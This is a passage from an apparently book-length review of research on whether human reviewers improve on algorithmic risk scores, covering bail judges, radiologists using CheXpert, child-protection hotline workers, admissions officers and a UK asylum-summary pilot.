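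Alex Albright also studied Kentucky, where the law turned low and moderate scores into a recommendation against cash bail. She found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In later work she separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, and found that the recommendation made judges more lenient. She argues that judges who follow official advice are partly protected from blame if the defendant goes on to offend. The BancaMia committees may have valued the score for the same reason.

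Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain non-violent crimes. The score is meant to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but that neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. Judges often departed from the score to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rates as high-risk because of their age. The judges may have been wrong about the risk, but many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, and a judge is entitled to consider that.

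Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. One possible reason for the contrast with Colorado is that a score is more useful to someone reading a long file. A bail score condenses a short criminal history that a judge can read in a minute, whereas a family's file may contain years of reports about several children and adults.

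## Whether reviewers know something the score leaves out

Reviewers can improve on a risk score only if the case file contains useful contextual information and they give it roughly the right weight. An experiment with radiologists and a study of bail judges have tested both conditions.

### Radiologists with and without the clinical history

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually has the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change what the image means. A cloudy patch might be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but cancer becomes more probable if the patient has no cough.

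Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this context helps. They had 227 professional radiologists review cases from a pool of 324 past patients, estimate the probability of various conditions, and decide whether each patient needed treatment or follow-up. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the clinical history, some with AI predictions, and some with both. The predictions came from CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which computes a probability for each condition from the image alone.

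Every radiologist saw the X-ray, so the experiment had no score-only group. It compared part of the file with the whole file, each with and without a score.

Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient once. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read 60 patients under all four displays, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, registered the main outcomes for the Vietnamese part in advance. These were the error in the probabilities and the share of wrong follow-up decisions.

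Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five specialists with at least ten years' experience rated all 324 patients. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Rating every patient avoids the selective labels problem, but "accuracy" here means agreement with the specialists, who had read the clinical histories. Radiologists who saw the history may have agreed more with the specialists partly because both groups had read the same notes, even where the notes were misleading. The results were similar under several other definitions of the standard, though all of these also relied on people's readings.

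Radiologists' estimates differed from the standard by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clinical history reduced this error by a statistically significant 4.0%, or a little under 0.01. AI predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not make them significantly more accurate, and radiologists who saw the predictions were about 4% slower. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that having the AI's prediction changed how much the history helped.

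A gain of 4.0% is small, but it is an average over many histories that may have contained little of use. Some of the doctors' notes had no clinical information at all. If a few histories were decisive and the rest useless, the average gain would be similarly small.

It is more surprising that the AI predictions didn't help, because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI's predictions didn't capture. Among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition than to those who didn't. Some of that information came from the patients' histories, and some may have come from details in the image that the AI missed.

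### Counting the same shadow twice

By Blackwell's theorem, a perfect reasoner can't do worse with extra information, but the radiologists sometimes did worse when they saw the AI's predictions. The predictions helped them when the AI gave a probability close to zero and hurt them when it gave one in the middle of the range. The radiologists also did worse with the AI when they had already been confident that a condition was absent, a judgment that was correct more often than not.

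To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the estimates of radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more common its prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A perfect reasoner would set both b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on his own reading, to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that he hadn't already taken from the X-ray. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. The equation also fitted best when it assumed that they ignored the overlap between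 the AI's evidence and their own, as if the AI had examined something other than the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9, and a certain shadow is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow multiplies the odds by nine and gets even odds, or 50%. The AI then gives a high prediction, which is also nine times as common in patients with pneumonia.

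If the AI was only responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 50%. If he treats it as new evidence, he multiplies the odds by nine again and ends up at 90%. If he ignores the overlap but gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, he multiplies the odds by 9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.8, and reaches 64%, which is still too high. But if the AI had found a separate sign that he had missed, 90% would be right and 64% much too low.

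Ignoring the overlap also explains the harm from middling predictions. Suppose the radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 50% and the AI's prediction is 30%. The AI's figure should usually lower his estimate, since it comes from the same image. But 30% is well above the base rate of 10%, so if he treats it as a separate finding, he will take it as evidence of pneumonia and raise his estimate. On average, the real radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, though the researchers calculated that a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

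Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap but made no other mistake. A negative number in the table means errors got smaller with the AI.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
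| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out, at +0.002. A perfect reasoner would have reduced the error by about 0.08, roughly a third of the total. Combining people with a score could therefore have produced a large gain in this experiment, but almost none of it materialised.

The explanation for the errors is less certain than the average effects, because the researchers did not register this model in advance. Fear of being sued, which could make radiologists reluctant to rule out a disease, is unlikely to explain the errors, because radiologists readily lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero. The errors varied among radiologists, 48% of whom were more accurate with the AI than without it.

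Radiologists should not simply trust the AI more. In the example, doing so without accounting for the overlap would push the estimate from 64% towards 90%, which is worse if the radiologist and the AI are both relying on the same shadow.

Agarwal and colleagues instead calculated whether each X-ray should go to the AI, a radiologist, or both, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, the AI would decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If a missed diagnosis were extremely costly, radiologists would read about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. These are simulations, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain.

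### Short and fuller descriptions of offenders

The radiologists had expertise and real context. A well-known series of experiments on reoffending tested how well people with neither could combine a few facts.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) had 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict who would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that American courts use. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have cited this result as evidence that such tools are no more accurate than lay people.

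Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's design had made the participants look better at predicting than they were. Participants learned after each prediction whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. The descriptions contained only a few facts, all of them good predictors. Because 48% of the defendants reoffended, a person who misjudged the base rate would lose little accuracy.

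Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied all three features. They told participants the base rate in every condition, but gave only some of them feedback on their answers. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the Broward County defendants. For people who got feedback, it includes only their last ten answers, after they had time to learn.

| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | Arrest for violent crime (base rate 11%) |
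|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Simple formula fitted to the same facts | 68% | 89% |

Nobody in these experiments reviewed a score. They compare people who have a short file with an algorithm working alone.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say Dressel and Farid's participants probably did well because of the feedback. The table suggests that feedback mattered much less than they say for the original task, where people without it were only two percentage points worse. It mattered for violent crime because people without it predicted far too much violence, even though they were given the base rate. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been right 89% of the time, and COMPAS and the formula were no more accurate than that either.

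The experiment on fuller descriptions used two other groups of offenders, whom officials had assessed with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a checklist covering ten areas of a person's life. Some participants saw only age, gender and number of past arrests. Others read a sentence on each of the ten areas, including work, education, friends and drinking. The fuller descriptions improved people's predictions little or not at all, but they improved the formula's ranking of offenders by risk.

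Lin and colleagues measured what share of reoffenders fell in the riskier half of each ranking. A random ranking would put 50% there. In the group with a 9% base rate, the share was 58% for people who had read the fuller descriptions and got no feedback, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the formula. In the other group, with a 29% base rate, the shares were 57%, 62% and 66%.

This is evidence about using information, but not about contextual information, because the LSI-R already used all ten areas and participants had no facts to find that the score left out. They failed to use relevant facts that a simple formula could use, which fits the lens-model finding that people rarely see useful patterns a formula misses. Professionals may also use only part of what they read. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a two-factor rule best fit the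 bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

Lin and colleagues think people would do even worse compared with algorithms if they had to read the irrelevant and contradictory material in real files. They might, but real files also sometimes contain a decisive fact, so the experiment can't show whether reading them would help or hurt. Scientific American reported that researchers who worked on the earlier study disputed the new results.

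Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' own estimates of risk and later tell them what happened. In the experiments, feedback taught people to predict fewer crimes. That would help judges who overestimate everybody's risk, but Lin and colleagues expect that teaching judges to tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones would be harder.

### The judges whose overrides helped

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who, unlike online volunteers, had experience of court. The judges saw a risk score and could override its recommendation. In 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

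The judges had both a file and a score, but the file was thin. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report gave two scores from 1 to 6, the recommendation and the facts behind the scores. It also gave other context, such as details of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and a pretrial services officer's warnings about things like mental illness or threats to a witness.

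A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because he releases fewer people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of a judge's discretion is then

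Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made the choice of defendants worse.

The second rate is hard to estimate because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody could observe what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem). The court assigned judges by rota, so judges on the same kind of shift got similar defendants. For each cut-off score, the researchers looked at how misconduct varied with the share of defendants that different judges released, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everybody. If they had made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants instead of extending the trend, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

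They estimate that discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random.

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who saw both the case file and the score with a simulated rule that follows the score, so their study can't show what the same judges would have done without a score. They also held the release rate equal, whereas the tool in the Dane County trial recommended cash bail much more often than the judge demanded it, so the two results need not conflict.

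The better judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in background. They were no more lenient or experienced, and their politics were similar. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data.

They did differ in how they used contextual information. For each group of judges, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed their model, so facts the model lacked must have improved their decisions. The other judges did worse than their model, just as Goldberg's clinicians did worse than formulas that imitated them. In lens model terms, C seems to have been above zero for the better judges and below zero for the rest.

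The weaker judges relied too much on an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little on the officer's warnings, which predicted more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they gave much more weight to race and other demographic factors than the better judges did, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

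Angelova and colleagues call the evidence on these differences suggestive, and 10% of 62 judges is about six people. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably, so a court couldn't use this method to let only the good judges override the score. The share of bad judges also depends on the method. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 study by Ashesh Rambachan, which used other bail data and weaker assumptions about what judges want, and found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Because 20% is a minimum, it is compatible with 90%, but it shows how much of the higher figure depends on assumptions.

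### When the model reads the notes as well

Whether a fact counts as contextual information depends on what the model takes as input. The clinical history was outside CheXpert's inputs mainly because privacy rules require someone to check medical text by hand before researchers can build a large dataset from it. Much of what the bail judges knew was on a printed report, and a language model could read both that report and the clinical history.

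Such a model would remove part of the case for showing reviewers the file. If it used the clinical history as effectively as the radiologists did, the 4.0% improvement would no longer be an advantage only people had. It could also weaken Meehl's broken-leg argument, because a language model has learned from general text that people with a leg in plaster tend to stay at home. It might recognise an employer's letter about wages reported twice even if it had never seen one in a benefits file.

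Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that machine learning has its largest advantage over older methods with complex data such as text, audio and video. Letting a model use the notes in a case file might therefore improve its scores more than applying a more sophisticated formula to age and past arrests.

This argument is still based on what models can read rather than on a trial of human review. None of the models in the radiology, reoffending and bail studies read free text, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to generative AI.

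A model that reads case notes can't use a fact that nobody wrote down, such as how a claimant sounded on the phone. Notes also contain people's judgements. When a pretrial officer writes that a defendant is a threat to the community, a model that uses the remark is relying on the officer's judgement. If the officer was wrong, the score will repeat the mistake while appearing to be independent of the officer.

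The radiologists double-counted evidence when they shared only an image with the AI. A reviewer who has read the same notes as the model shares almost all of its information, so a high score will often reflect evidence he has already considered. He may feel that the score confirms his suspicion when both come from the same sentence in the notes.

The most useful experiment would give some reviewers only a score that a model computed from the whole file, and give others both the score and the file. If both groups decided equally well, reviewers would no longer need the file to predict the outcome, though they would still need it to check the facts and give reasons.

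## Whether reviewers notice a wrong score

Case files should be most useful when the score is wrong, but researchers seldom know which scores were wrong. An exception is Allegheny County's child protection hotline, where a technical fault produced wrong scores for more than a year.

### Zeros in the hotline's data

The county's tool computed its score from facts it looked up in several databases. After the tool launched in August 2016, some of these lookups wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports might count as having none. Workers could still open the records, which were correct.

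De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals, excluding those the county had to investigate regardless of score. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones, so they weren't simply following the screen.

| Referrals | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
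| Displayed as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Displayed as "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Workers could decline to investigate even a "mandatory" referral if a supervisor approved. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the investigation rates for correct and mistaken flags must differ by more than nine points. Still, a family with a mistaken flag was more likely than not to get a visit.

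Workers were much better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated the most dangerous referrals about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. When a score was too high, they showed little sign of correcting for it except at the top of the scale. One possible reason is that an earlier removal from home stands out in a family's records, whereas workers can catch a score that is too high only by noticing that something is missing. Workers may also fear overlooking a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit.

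Professionals elsewhere have erred in the other direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where clerical mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

The results of the investigations support the hotline workers' choices. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that investigators do not see the score. The score therefore could not have directly influenced their findings.

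### Catching errors without looking for them

None of this proves that workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. Even if a worker never looks at the scores, their decisions will differ from wrong scores more often than from right ones, provided their own judgement is better than chance.

Evidence of good oversight has to show that reviewers reject wrong scores and also keep most of the benefit of right ones. Suppose a score gives the right yes-or-no answer in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who ignores it is right 70% of the time, whether the score is right or wrong. He disagrees with 140 of the 200 wrong scores, which looks like alert oversight, but he also disagrees with 240 of the 800 right ones. He decides 700 cases correctly, 100 fewer than if he had always followed the score.

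The Allegheny workers did not completely ignore the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the referrals it would correctly have flagged as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Part of that rise may come from the need for a supervisor's approval. The county also cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which workers' decisions matched their own ratings of risk and safety better than they matched the score. The workers probably decided most cases from the call and the records, which contained the history missing from the faulty scores, and also gave the score some weight.

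The "correct" scores are also a problem, because De-Arteaga and colleagues had to calculate them afterwards. Some inputs differed because of the fault, and others because the case had developed, for instance when the agency identified a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations added facts that raised the recalculated scores, workers would appear to have spotted errors that did not exist when they took the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later changes mattered less than the fault, which seems likely, but their results don't separate the two.

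They consider access to the records a key reason for the workers' success. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because every worker had the records. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score, and the tool gave no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded workers not to look any further.

Whether reviewers notice a wrong score may depend a good deal on their experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. This doesn't show that newer workers would accept a wrong score, but the Allegheny result may not hold as those senior workers leave.

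The county has also made its scores more binding. The default is now to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and any child in the household is under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. But the default for low scores discourages the kind of override that workers made most successfully in 2016 and 2017, when they investigated families whose scores were too low.

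### The gap between Black and white children

When workers departed from the score, they also changed which families the county investigated. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' real decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The rule would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who had the file and the score, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

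The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives that paper's figures for the share of children investigated.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the file, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
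| Workers with the file and the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Hypothetical rule (score of 15 or more) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap hardly changed when workers received the score, so the rule would have produced a much wider gap than the workers did, with or without the tool. The rule would also have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated 47%. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the threshold of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers made, but this is no longer true with the better data. The difference in volume can't fully explain the wider gap, because investigating only the children with mandatory flags would have produced a gap of 11.7 points with far fewer investigations than the workers made.

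A wide racial gap could reflect biased records, real differences in children's needs, or both, so it doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. The accuracy comparison is also inconclusive. In the original analysis, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the better data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either was more accurate. Their measure of accuracy counts later foster care and new reports, both of which depend partly on whether the county investigated. Both analyses also use the corrected scores, so some of the apparent disagreements before 2018 were with scores that workers never saw.

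To find out why workers disagreed with the tool, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. One caseworker wanted to dismiss a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. This comes close to Meehl's broken-leg example, since a single fact made the score irrelevant to the decision. Another caseworker planned to investigate a low-scoring report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a third case, in which a worker searched the criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant.

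Workers also corrected for faults that the tool may not have had. Nine of the 13 thought it scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and some gave welfare benefits as an example. According to county documents that Cheng and colleagues cite, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The workers could still have been right about other records, such as those from public mental health care. But the county's summary describes interviews in which workers did not know what data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out.

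### Profiles that did not stop the pull

Vaccaro and Waldo planted wrong risk scores in a 2019 study. Online participants read short profiles of 40 defendants from Broward County. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record.

Vaccaro and Waldo first tested real COMPAS scores on 225 people, 75 in each of three groups. Participants were right 54.2% of the time with the profile alone, 51.0% with the score added, and 53.5% with the score and a written warning about possible racial bias. These differences could easily be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right about 65% of the time, so participants could have done better by copying it.

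Vaccaro and Waldo then altered the scores, adding three points for one group of participants and subtracting three for another, within the limits of a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' risk ratings for the same defendants averaged 5.96 with the raised scores and 3.88 with the lowered ones. The altered scores differed by at most six points, so the ratings moved by at least 35% of the difference. Vaccaro and Waldo's own estimate, averaged over the defendants, is 57%.

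The profile clearly did not protect participants from a wrong score, but it may still have helped. Someone with no profile would presumably repeat the score, a pull of nearly 100%. If so, the profile removed roughly half of the pull, but the experiment had no score-only group to test this. Like other vignettes, the profile also gave participants little to check the score against.

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found a much smaller effect. Its 103 participants, most of whom said they had served on a jury, predicted whether each of 50 defendants would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the program was right 68% of the time.

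Participants changed only 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), and 340 of those changes were towards the computer's prediction. The 7.6% figure understates the prediction's influence, because participants had already agreed with it 72% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 23% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

Participants showed no reliable ability to tell good advice from bad. The published counts imply that the computer was wrong about 12 of the 50 defendants. It missed nine who reoffended and wrongly predicted a new crime for three. Participants followed predictions of a new crime less often when they were wrong, but followed wrong predictions of no new crime slightly more often than correct ones. Neither pattern was statistically significant once Grgić-Hlača and colleagues allowed for other differences between the defendants.

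In further experiments with groups of 20, participants relied on the advice more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they learned the true outcome after each case or earned money for accuracy. An office that rewards staff for agreeing with its model could therefore increase agreement without improving anyone's judgement, although pay in a short online experiment is weak evidence of how staff respond to pressure at work.

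The difference between the two sets of experiments probably has a lot to do with how people answered. A score that moves someone's estimate from 30% to 45% changes their answer on a percentage scale, but it may not change a yes-or-no answer. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found this pattern in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, where online participants moved their probability estimates substantially towards the score but rarely changed their predictions of whether someone would be arrested again.

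Fogliato and colleagues also question whether anchoring explains the scores' influence. If it did, people who saw the score from the start should have ended up closer to it than people who first gave their own estimate, but the second group ended up closer. The scores still influenced them, so this result bears more on why the scores influenced people than on whether they did. Participants spent a median of only ten seconds on each case, so the study is a poor test of what careful reading can achieve.

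Irrelevant numbers can influence even trained professionals. Vaccaro and Waldo cite a 2006 experiment in which judges threw loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The judges' sentences averaged five months after a low throw and eight months after a high one.

### Two scores for each college applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested admissions officers at work. In 2022, officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 that ranked the applicant's predicted chance of admission. Two models each scored every applicant. They used the same method and inputs, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. On earlier data, their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88.

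The two models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which score the officers would see, so they could vary the score without using a model they knew to be worse. Officers also had the application, including essays and recommendation letters.

Among the 14,305 applicants whom the two models scored differently, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger differences between the two scores did not consistently produce larger effects.

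Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects much larger than one percentage point. That is reassuring for the university as a whole but less so for an applicant, because one percentage point is about a quarter of a 4% chance of admission. Nearly half the disagreements were also by only one step on the scale. The trial therefore shows that small, arbitrary differences in a score had little effect on average, but it is much weaker evidence about large errors.

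Insensitivity to the score also doesn't show that the officers provided good oversight, since officers who admitted people at random would be just as insensitive to it. The officers may have checked each score against the application and discounted it when the two conflicted. They may also have ignored the scores altogether, in which case a correct warning would have had no more effect than a mistaken one. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because there are no correct admission decisions to compare theirs with, and the models only predicted what the university would have done in the past.

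Lee and colleagues make the same point and cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Why the experts seem to resist better

| | Reviewers | Time per case | Evidence | How binding the score was | Pull of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers and supervisors | Enough to search the records | The call and county records | Supervisor had to approve dropping a flagged referral | Partial, weak when the score was too low |
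| Vaccaro and Waldo | Online participants | About 20 seconds | Short profile | Not binding | At least 35% of the difference in scores |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Online participants | About 30 seconds for two answers | Short profile | Not binding | 23% of disagreements |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Not measured | Full application | Guidance without a cut-off | Too small to detect |

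The professionals resisted the score better than the online participants did. But they also had fuller files, more training and real responsibility, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped. Expertise and a full file are not always enough, since the fraud analysts had both and in one experiment were still less accurate with a score than without one.

The hotline workers overrode about a third of their mandatory flags, even though a binding score should be harder to resist. They may have done so because the county let them and they had a colleague to share the decision with. The online participants could ignore the score without consequences, but they had little else to rely on.

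Whether reviewers notice a wrong score also depends on the type of error. In Allegheny, a fault corrupted the model's inputs, but the correct facts were in the records. If the model had instead given a correct fact far too much weight, workers could not have found the error in any one family's records. They might have noticed it only after seeing many similar cases turn out differently than the scores predicted.

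### An experiment that would vary the file

All these reviewers had some evidence about the case. To measure what the evidence contributes, researchers would need to withhold it from some reviewers. They could give professional reviewers closed cases with known outcomes, so that a planted error would not harm any family or defendant. They would randomly decide whether each reviewer saw the full file or only the score, and whether the score was correct or wrong.

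The pull of a score can be calculated separately for reviewers with and without the file:

pull = (average judgement with a high score − average judgement with a low score) ÷ (high score − low score)

If the pull were 0.95 without the file and 0.55 with it, the file would have reduced the pull by 0.40. Researchers would also have to check that the file did not lead reviewers away from correct scores just as often as from wrong ones, as it would for the reviewer in the earlier example who never looks at the scores. A group that saw only the file would show whether the other groups gained anything from having a score.

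Some of the planted errors should be false inputs that reviewers could catch by reading the file, such as an earlier removal missing from the data behind the score. Others should be wrong weights, which reviewers couldn't detect from the file. If reviewers resisted only the errors from false inputs, that would be good evidence that they were checking the score against the file. If they resisted both kinds equally, they would probably just be relying less on the score overall.

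## Whether a summary or an explanation can replace the file

If a score relies on a false input, a reviewer may find the correct fact in the case file. A summary is harder to check because its worst error may be leaving out a fact.

A score of 0.83 contains no reasons, whereas a summary keeps some of them. Suppose an asylum seeker tells an interviewer that the police searched her house and came back a week later with a warrant for her arrest. A caseworker who reads about the search in a summary can weigh it, ask about it and cite it in the decision. But if the summary omits the warrant, the rest reads just as smoothly and nothing points to a gap. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that summarising always involves omission, simplification and selection. (Open Rights Group is a British organisation that campaigns on digital rights.)

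By Blackwell's theorem, a perfect reasoner could never do better with a summary written only from the file than with the file itself. But real caseworkers get tired, and a good summary might help them. Suppose 1,000 claims each depend on one detail, and caseworkers who have only the transcript notice it in 800 of them. If summaries include the detail in 900 claims, and caseworkers who read the summary and then skim the transcript find 30 of the 100 missing details, they notice 930 in total.

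The average decision improves, but some claimants are worse off, and a study that measured only average quality would not show this. If the 100 omitted details were no harder to spot than the others, caseworkers without a summary would have noticed about 80 of them. With the summary, they notice 30, so about 50 people are worse off because of the omissions.

### The pilot of asylum summaries

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for caseworkers. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a pilot in two offices that the department chose because they were available.

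The pilot had two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The evaluation doesn't mention random assignment. Both groups had the transcript, so the pilot compared the file alone with the file plus a summary, and nobody decided from the summary alone.

Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Transcript review was 23 minutes (32%) faster on average with the tool, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. References would let a caseworker check a doubtful sentence in seconds, but they wouldn't help the caseworker find a fact that the summary omits.

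Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with human checking. Removing summaries may also have made the time saved look larger than it was. If long or confusing interviews produced most of the bad summaries, some of the slowest cases dropped out of the test group but stayed in the comparison group.

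In the evaluation's survey after the first phase, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is about six of only 26 respondents. About 20 of the 26 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information. The department ignored the survey after the second phase because only six people answered it.

The department did measure decision quality, but not well enough to rule out harm. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and judged a similar share sound in each. The evaluation concludes that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse, but it doesn't report the sample size or the shares.

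Even a review of every logged case would have been too small to settle the question. According to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, only 52% of asylum decisions met the department's own standards in internal checks in 2024. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, later reported significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions. If about half of all decisions pass, comparing 334 cases with 95 gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The tool could have lowered the pass rate from 52% to 42% without a clear difference appearing in the review.

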